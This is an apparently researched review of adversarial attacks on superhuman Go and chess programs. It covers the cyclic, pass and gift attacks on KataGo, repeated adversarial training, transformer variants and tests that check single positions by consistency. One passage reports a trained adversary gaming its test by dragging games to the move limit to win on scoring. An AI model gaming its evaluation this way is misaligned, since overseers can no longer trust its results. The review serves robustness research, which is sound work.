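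Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. Its training games use many rule sets, and the network receives the current one as input. The rule set used in the experiment was at least as common in training as any other. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for human opponents' convenience.

The rules remove some dead stones before counting, but only from areas enclosed by *pass-alive* groups, which the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed every turn. The groups around KataGo's territory in these games are not pass-alive, and the critic withdrew the objection after checking the definition. The effect of search also counts against the objection. With a few more visits, KataGo finds that passing loses and plays on, whereas a program playing by human rules would pass however long it searched.

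Another commenter in the same discussion accepted that the pass attack exposed a real error in the network but doubted that it mattered, because the raw network only has to suggest moves to the search, and the search corrects this mistake almost at once. The commenter added that teaching the network to recognize such positions might use up capacity that now serves ordinary play. This is a fair description of KataGo as people use it, with search.

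In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) think it is largely luck that the fault does no harm under human rules, since KataGo has no built-in concept of how people play. They add that its harmlessness under those rules may also be why it lasted for years, because if people had been able to win this way, someone might have found it and Wu might have fixed it.

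### Blocking the pass and searching again

The researchers made the pass attack impossible and ran the search again. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research group behind much of the project, explains that they did not want new adversaries to get stuck on the same exploit. They added a fixed rule to KataGo that lets it pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The old adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits it won 461.

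The rule that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo introduced a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player fills one of them first loses stones. Passing is often the right choice, but the defended KataGo can't do it. The researchers discovered this weakness when they trained one adversary from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. This adversary learned to set up seki and beat the defended KataGo consistently, but it lost to the original. Changing the initial weights had led the same training method to a different flaw.

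The adversary that started from random weights found the cyclic attack, though not directly. The team's Go expert reviewed games from about ten points in its training. At first it beat only the weakest network, and in no consistent way. By about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network, which played without search. It led KataGo to build one large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo failed to save the group, often filling one of its last two liberties itself. This method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

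From about 270 million steps, the large group was usually a ring. The adversary started winning consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, when it had begun to build traps that took more moves to close.

The adversary could therefore learn the cyclic attack in stages, unlike the combination lock's sequence, which earns no reward until it is complete. Earlier, cruder attacks already beat the weaker or non-searching versions of KataGo that the curriculum supplied, so the adversary had wins to learn from long before it could beat the full program. Against the final victim alone, those early attacks would have won almost no games.

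### A cyclic game from start to finish

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary plays White. The adversary plays poor, unusual moves from the beginning, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 percent. A strong human in Black's place would also have a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary starts a small group in the upper left that is dead by normal judgment. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, which leaves KataGo in control of the center. The researchers suspect this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

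Around move 74 the adversary, playing white, begins to use the "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds the black KataGo stones that enclose them. KataGo connects its stones into a loop around the small white group. The loop now has white stones both inside and outside it and is running out of ways to escape.

Until White plays move 189, KataGo can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The saving moves are simple, and the researchers think someone who had been playing for a few months might find one, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189 nothing can save the ring, and KataGo has no way to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

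When the attack fails, the adversary often loses by a large margin, because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games, includes eight against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### Win rates and cost

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

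| KataGo's visits per move | Pass defense | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The results without the pass defense show that the attack doesn't depend on a weakness in that defense. If the adversary played each color equally often, the 97.3 percent result implies that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95.

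The last two rows are based on few games. A rate of 72 percent over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 84 percent, and for 82 percent the range is about 69 to 91, so the drop between one million and ten million visits could be chance. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers also ran many parts of KataGo's search in parallel, which tends to weaken play somewhat for a given number of visits. KataGo is still far stronger than any human at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

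Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100-days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, won 94 percent of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of the compute after that went to running KataGo's search in the final stages of the curriculum. The adversary played far fewer games in training than KataGo, about a million compared with 57 million.

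Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Searching more didn't help and may have hurt. A better model of KataGo was more useful. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in 5 of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers replayed those five positions with the recursive search. Simulating 10 visits for KataGo was enough for the adversary to find the right move in two of the five, and 100 visits was enough in three of the five. The last one needed 100,000. KataGo therefore won some games because the adversary predicted its moves poorly.

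### Whether more search protects KataGo

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, which suggests that search makes KataGo safer, but the matches alone don't prove it. Some of the drop may come from the adversary's poorer predictions, as in the AlphaZero tests. KataGo might also happen to build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

To remove these effects, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then reran KataGo's search from those positions with more visits. It chose a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Here the researchers used saved positions to diagnose a failure that whole games had already exposed.

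Search does improve KataGo's judgment, but the adversary partly offset this with further training. In 25 games that an earlier adversary won against the weaker search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring. In 25 games that the final adversary won against ten million visits, the average was 8.4, so KataGo has to look further ahead to discover the danger.

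The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move every time. A billion visits is about 100 times the search used in typical tournaments between computers, so more hardware alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

### What goes wrong inside the network

For most of a game it loses, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth before it consistently predicts a loss. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

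To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. They changed the color of one or two stones, or moved one stone by one point, to break the ring without changing the liberties or the best moves. They then compared the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, between the two positions in each pair. KataGo's activations are arranged in *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board.

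The two positions looked similar at layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on some cyclic positions. The effect did not appear when the ring was already broken and the researchers made another small change that left it broken.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but the error may begin earlier. The later network gradually diverged from the original after about layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues also did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment improved, so the comparison shows where the ring has a visible effect but not what causes the mistake.

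Wu proposed an explanation in comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning each layer combines information only from neighboring points. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If the group is a line or a branching shape, each total reaches an end and stops. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the group as very safe. Wu said he was over 70 percent confident in the general idea. In his tests, the misjudgment consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded.

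He also estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, too few for training to teach the network a more complicated method that handles them correctly. Later evidence fits this part of his explanation better than the part about convolution. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a Go program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network also loses to cyclic attacks. The paper names self-play as a likely remaining cause.

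Wu had seen the misjudgment before. In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that he had tested other programs a couple of years earlier and found that they had great trouble with groups of this shape. The researchers did not know this when they trained the adversary, and nobody knew that an opponent could reliably produce such groups. The adversary's main contribution was a way to reach the error from an empty board against a program trying to win.

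### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. Even the best human players almost never beat programs of this strength.

The adversary had a serious handicap in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. When Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, positions with large rings, all of them made severe errors like KataGo's, so the adversary's low win rates do not mean that the other programs judge rings better. Small differences in style can decide whether a program completes the ring, and the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's style. A person who learned the strategy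 from the adversary's games beat Leela Zero without help from a computer, so an opponent that could adapt was able to exploit the weakness.

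## KataGo after the repairs: why new attacks kept working

In December 2022, David Wu began repairing KataGo by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games, about one in 1,250, from saved positions written by hand and modeled on the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides, so it trained on how each ring turned out. When people playing online found other kinds of rings that fooled KataGo, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but it started winning again after researchers trained it further against the repaired network.

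In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR AI tracked KataGo's repairs and the new attacks on it into 2024. They also tried two defenses of their own: repeated rounds of training against adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. For each defended program, they found a new adversary that won most of its games against it, at search settings where the program plays better than any human.

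They judged the defenses by three standards. A robust program should not lose through mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. Training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute. And when the program is in danger of making a mistake, more search should quickly correct the mistake. Every defended version failed the first standard. Against a cyclic attack, the program only needs to capture the adversary's weak stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties, and amateurs find this reply almost every time.

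### Starting training games from ring positions

KataGo's developers already used chosen starting positions to correct blind spots. About 14 percent of its self-play games begin from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, such as difficult corner openings. The ring positions extended this practice and are an example of editing, since a person sets up the board before play starts.

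The table shows how the repaired networks performed against new adversaries. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train that KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's share is 10 percent here instead of 14.

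| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
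| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The May 2024 network had received almost five times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network, yet it lost more often at 4,096 visits. The two networks faced different adversaries, so this doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse. But a low win rate for one adversary was a poor guide to how often the next one could win.

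### The gift attack

The *gift attack* exploits a mistake unrelated to rings. The researchers found it by starting from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, when it could beat KataGo only if KataGo played without search. They hoped that starting this early would lead to a different strategy. They trained the copy against the December 2023 network, raising the victim's search step by step from 4 visits to 512.

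The attack relies on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. The adversary has a group that is surrounded and dead, because it encloses only one safe empty point. KataGo has a single stone caught beside it.
2. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first, for no good reason. The adversary can now capture both.
3. The adversary captures the two stones by placing one of its own.
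4. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return. But this would leave one KataGo stone where there was one before the gift, with the rest of the board unchanged, so superko forbids it.
5. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses its next turn to secure a second safe point, and the dead group comes back to life.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the same project, follows one game in detail. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is harmless, and does so repeatedly afterward. The gift revives a large group at the top of the board at move 344 and another on the left at move 366, and KataGo loses by 10.5 points.

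The error is odd because KataGo trained under superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

The repair does not seem to have created this weakness. The gift adversary wins only against recent networks, but Wu found that older ones misjudged the same positions. The adversary had probably specialized in steering one particular network into those positions. Its win rate falls sharply when KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits, because the search then reaches the moves that follow the gift. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network reaches human level by 64 visits, so it is still well above that level at 512.

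The search for the gift attack also exposed a fault in the test. During training, the adversary learned to drag out games with long repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit. The software then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. By the time the researchers intervened, 59 percent of games were ending at the limit. They first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22 percent, and then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, which reduced it to zero.

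### New rings against the repaired networks

The researchers developed the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network by starting with the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and training it over several months against each new version of KataGo as it came out. The resulting adversary built almost exactly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on ring positions had removed many of the ways to fool KataGo, so the adversary had to specialize in one that remained.

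The researchers told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from the attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. The gift adversary, which had won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games.

The next attack used a bigger, oblong ring and took less compute to find. It needed 293 V100-days of further training, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, and the adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped. It never trained against KataGo at more than 1,024 visits, but it won 56 percent of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits.

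### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's positions covered only attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of future attacks by alternating between the two sides. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the other 82 percent against itself, so that it keeps its general strength. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
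2. Freeze the new KataGo, and train the adversary further until it wins again or reaches a limit on compute.

All of these games began from an empty board. Starting this way takes more games than starting from ring positions, because the adversary has to build each ring first, but it doesn't require anyone who knows Go well enough to write those positions.

Each time, KataGo soon learned to win over 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept its advantage over all earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even against opponents that play Go badly. Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much compute as defending against them, with 5,114 V100-days for the nine attacking steps and 282 for the nine defensive steps.

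The ninth adversary, trained against the final KataGo, won 59 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its training used 26 percent as much compute as the final KataGo's, if the compute spent on the earlier adversaries is counted as part of the defense. It also won 36 percent at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. Wu's positions and the nine rounds had therefore left some of the same weakness in place.

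A real attacker would not have copies of KataGo from the intermediate rounds, so the researchers again took the early copy of the original adversary and trained it directly against the final KataGo. This took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The resulting adversary won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture and leads KataGo to build a ring held together by *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones separated by a gap one point wide. A bamboo joint is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect on the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo should capture one of the exposed stones, but it connects the joint instead and loses the whole ring on the next move.

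Another adversary, trained from the finished cyclic adversary, had similar results, winning 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 5 percent when it used 4,096. So the nine rounds helped when KataGo searched deeply. The original adversary had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low visits to beating it at high visits, but both of these adversaries stopped improving. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary on LessWrong, also reports that new attacks took more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

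It is hard to know how much protection this provides. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Starting points mattered in ways the researchers couldn't predict. For example, an adversary that began with KataGo's own weights didn't improve in 50 million training steps. And at 65,536 visits the ninth adversary still won 42 percent of its games, so a weakness remained that another search could find.

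The defense made ordinary play somewhat weaker. The original network won 66 percent of games against the final KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolution makes the network count a ring's liberties more than once. A *transformer*, the type of network used in language models, can compare every part of the board with every other part in a single layer. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should not have it.

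Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch, only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the error from KataGo's games. They estimate that it plays just below the highest human rating on record with 32,768 visits and above that rating with 65,536.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against this transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The transformer was only lightly trained. The adversary's further training used about three-quarters as much compute as the transformer's entire training, and all of the adversary's training together used 4.7 times as much.

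The researchers also trained a small convolutional network the same way, and the adversary trained against the transformer easily beat the convolutional network too. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and the weakness grew as they got better at Go. The transformer was somewhat stronger when it became vulnerable than the convolutional network was, so it may be slightly more robust.

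The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board. This suggests the problem was not that 16 layers are too few to analyze a whole board, since it should then have done much better on small boards. The researchers also built a ring on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too.

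### What causes the weakness

These results show that convolution isn't a necessary cause, but Wu's account of the error itself could still be right. A transformer can process the whole board at once, but it may still learn the same local way of counting liberties if that works in nearly all its training games. A much deeper transformer, or some other design, might still avoid the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the type of network still matters. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two 10-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other was a hybrid of convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of these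 games and the hybrid lost 24 percent. Since the two had the same training data, the difference must come from their design.

But the paper describes no adversary trained against the hybrid. Such a test is needed because the self-play transformer also did well against the original adversary, losing only 2.5 percent of its games, but after further training the adversary won 78 percent.

New attacks may also have kept working because self-play was too narrow and left gaps in what the agents learned. The transformer won two of its three games against professionals, but lost the third after its opponent, Ryan Li, chose a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from the opening to its training. The transformer trained without those positions and developed the weakness again.

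Self-play can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions. The hybrid won most of its games from the same positions, so they were winnable for a network of roughly that strength. Rings of this kind are probably rare in human games too. Who plays the training games may therefore matter less than how rarely those games contain a ring whose safety is in doubt.

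The nine rounds of training show that adding more rings to the training games is not enough either. Nearly a fifth of KataGo's games in those rounds were against an opponent that specialized in building rings, and KataGo learned to beat each version without learning to judge rings in general. The tactics change depending on whether the ring is large or small, whether it is solid or loosely connected, and whether the group inside it is alive or dead. Once an adversary finds one variation that works, it has no reason to look for another, so KataGo sees only a few of the possibilities in each round of defense. These differences matter little to a person, who would defend against all of the adversaries from those rounds in much the same way.

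This points to a more general limit of deep learning: networks learn many separate cases instead of the rule that connects them. The experiments can't distinguish this from a fault in AlphaZero-style training, because every superhuman program attacked was trained that way. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that approximates an unexploitable strategy. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack, which would remove the frozen target that reset search depends on.

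### Go-Exploit: self-play from an archive

If self-play covers too few positions, starting more games from mid-game positions may help. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, adapted Go-Explore's archive for AlphaZero and called the result Go-Exploit. Some of its self-play games begin from the normal starting position, and the rest begin from a position drawn at random from an archive. Play then continues as in AlphaZero.

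They tested filling the archive either with positions that occurred in the program's games or with positions that the program only considered in its lookahead, which can be reached through moves that neither side went on to play.

Starting partway through a game also gives the value network more results to learn from. AlphaZero's value network gets only one result from each full game, shared by all its positions. Games that start later are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many in the same amount of training.

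In 9 by 9 Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 64 and 67 percent against AlphaZero at the end of training. They had also seen more distinct late-game positions than AlphaZero, and their value estimates were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.21 to 0.24 on positions from complete games, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero. In the simpler game of Connect Four, Go-Exploit also learned faster than a version of AlphaZero that used KataGo's methods for varying how games begin.

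Trudeau and Bowling measured strength, learning speed and value error, but did not report training an adversary against the finished program, so nobody knows whether Go-Exploit is more robust. Their board was also too small to test the cyclic attack, since the original adversary won with it only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

This version may not cure the weakness. Its archive contains only positions that the program has reached or considered, and it can hold several copies of the same position, so uniform random selection favors common ones. If critical rings appear in fewer than one in a thousand games, as Wu estimates, they would remain rare in the archive. Go-Explore addresses this problem by giving more weight to states it has seldom visited. Trudeau and Bowling leave other ways of selecting positions to future work. A version that also stored positions from an adversary's wins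 would resemble Wu's repair, except that a program would choose the positions instead of a person.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The most recent KataGo network attacked in published work dates from May 2024, and the tests took place that summer. It was the strongest network of its size, but a larger and stronger series had also appeared that May. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks because they would have had to adapt their software first.

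KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. According to its public update log, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier networks. The project began switching its self-play to them in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks.

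The log has no mention of cyclic or gift attacks. Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness. But the transformer it tested had far less training than KataGo's and wasn't trained on ring positions, so the new networks could be considerably more robust. KataGo's ratings don't show whether they are, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which aren't designed to build rings around one another's stones. Testing whether the weakness remains would require training another adversary against the current network, and no newer attack on KataGo appears to have been published.

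## Go, chess and solved games: testing the agent on single positions

Training a new adversary against KataGo can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Getting one move from KataGo takes seconds at most, so a tester can check hundreds of thousands of positions with a small fraction of that compute. The tester takes a saved position, edits it or restates it in an equivalent form, and looks at the move or evaluation that the program returns. Without playing the game out, the tester has no final score to show whether the answer was wrong, and the program is the better player. Researchers have therefore checked answers using a stronger engine, the consistency of the program's own answers and, where the game is small enough, an exact solver.

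### A stronger engine as judge

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took finished games of Go and added one or two stones that should make no difference. They looked for cases where the extra stones made a strong program misjudge the position or play a move that a beginner could see was bad.

Their judge was KataGo with 800 visits per move. Let s be a position from a real game with the tested program to move, and let s′ be the same position after the edit. In the two-stone version, each player adds one stone. In the one-stone version, one player adds a stone and the other passes. Either way, it is then the tested program's turn again. Write V(s) for the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of that program's chance of winning. The edit is acceptable if

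|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

In the two-stone version, each stone must also pass this test by itself, so two important moves can't pass by cancelling each other out. The stones may only go on points that already clearly belong to one player, where people can usually confirm that a stone achieves nothing.

The judge relies on the same kind of network as the programs it judges, so the extra stones may mislead it too. Lan and colleagues correct for this with a hint. They take the judge's best move in the original position, m, play it in the edited position, and have the judge evaluate the result. It is then the opponent's turn, so the program's winning chance is one minus the judge's estimate. The corrected value of the edited position is

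max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after m) ).

If the judge overlooks m because of the extra stones, the hint makes it consider m anyway. With this correction, a program can even judge its own mistakes.

The researchers looked for two kinds of failure. In a *value attack*, the program's own estimate of its winning chance, v, is about right before the edit and badly wrong after it:

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ θ.

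Here θ is the size of error the tester is looking for. At θ = 0.5, the program might estimate its chance of winning at 30 percent in a position where the judge estimates it at 80 percent.

In a *policy attack*, the program's move gets worse. Let a be its move in s and a′ its move in s′, and let Q be the judge's estimate of the winning chance after a given move. The attack succeeds if

|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ θ.

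Lan and colleagues also require that a still be a good move in the edited position and that a′ be a bad move in the original, so that a person can easily confirm the mistake.

Their first example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against itself. Black can kill a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits finds this move. The researchers then add two pointless stones on the edge of the board, at B19 and P1. KataGo now plays E11, which rescues four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1. The network's probability for E1 has become so low that 50 visits aren't enough for the search to discover how good the move is.

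#### Finding the bad edits quickly

An average game offers about 600,000 edited positions. Running the judge on all of them would be slow, because each of its evaluations takes 800 visits, while a program without search needs only one. Lan and colleagues avoid most of this work with a short piece of algebra. If the program's estimate is wrong by at least θ in the edited position, and the judge's values for the two positions differ by at most 0.1, then

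|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ θ − 0.1.

The judge needs to compute V(s) only once per original position. The tester can then run the faster program on every edit and discard the more than 99 percent that fail this inequality. The search also works backward from the end of the game. A move that gains something late would usually have gained something earlier too, so the judge doesn't need to recheck it at every turn. In the two-stone policy attack on KataGo's network, the judge evaluated an average of 666 positions per game and the network about 128,000. The search was 155 times faster than brute force.

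#### How often the programs failed

With the error threshold θ set at 0.5, attacks using up to two stones succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of games against the networks of the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. A single stone led KataGo, by far the strongest of the four, into a bad move in 70 percent of games, compared with 87 to 93 percent for the others. But KataGo's win estimates were about as easy to distort as theirs. With θ raised to 0.9, two stones still caused an error that large in KataGo's win estimate in 62 percent of games and in its choice of move in 48 percent.

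Search made the attack harder only after a certain point. The table shows results for KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero games, with θ = 0.5.

| KataGo's visits | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58 percent as the share of games in which KataGo plays a losing move. In the detailed results, 58 percent is the rate of wrong estimates, and the rate of wrong moves is 68 percent.

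These percentages count games in which the search found at least one bad edit among hundreds of thousands, so a stone added at random would rarely cause a mistake. The tests also stopped at 50 visits. Lan and colleagues note that other programs are superhuman at that setting, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 128 visits to surpass every human. The percentages fell steeply between 25 and 50 visits, so it is unclear how many of these failures would remain at superhuman strength.

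Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them and, after longer discussion, in the other 10. They also recognized every bad move by a network without search when given the original move for comparison. For programs with search, they could confirm only 70 percent of the bad moves, because search removes the crudest mistakes and leaves subtler ones. This is a small example of weaker overseers checking a stronger agent, and it worked less well as the agent got better.

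The same approach worked in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The tested network had won all 1,000 games against an older search program, but in 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found mistakes that the older program could recognize.

### Consistency as judge

The strongest program can't be checked against a stronger one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead have the same program evaluate two positions whose true values must be equal. If the evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

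They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, with 400 visits per position. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers used four rules:

- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
- **Color swap.** Giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White, with the turn swapped as well, leaves the player to move in the same situation.
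- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the program's own best move.

For the first rule, they generated 200,000 positions with four pieces on each side, because positions without pawns are rare in master games. For each of the other rules, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

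| Rule | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Color swap | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03 percent). In one, from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. After the move, its estimate for Black fell to zero, because the move lets White force checkmate.

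When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as many visits, 3,200 instead of 400, violations of the recommended-move rule became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the contradiction. The decline is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If this continues, each further reduction will require multiplying the search again. No amount of search the researchers tried removed the smaller contradictions.

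The researchers also replaced random sampling with a *genetic algorithm*, which builds new positions from those that came closest to failing. It starts with 1,000 random boards and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It keeps the highest-scoring boards, exchanges pieces between pairs of them, makes small random changes, and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting over. With Leela at 1,600 visits and 50,000 positions per method, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in about 0.01 percent of positions. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.09 percent in its first run, and in 0.08 and 0.2 percent in two repeat runs. It found fewer small differences because it concentrated on large ones, with 8.9 percent of positions above 0.05 compared with 15 percent for random sampling.

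Guided search works here because contradictions between two estimates vary in size, so the search has something to follow before it reaches a serious failure. The size of the gap can be a useful guide even where both estimates are wrong, unlike the program's own estimate of who is winning.

Consistency checks can miss errors because a program can be consistently wrong. A Go program that averaged its evaluation over all eight rotations and reflections of the board would pass every symmetry check but could still misjudge a ring-shaped group. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing their checks doesn't make a program trustworthy.

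Passing one check may not help with another, either. The same researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to forecast events. In 10.9 percent of cases, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from one by more than 0.2. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9 percent, but the share of large disagreements between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

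### An exact solver as judge

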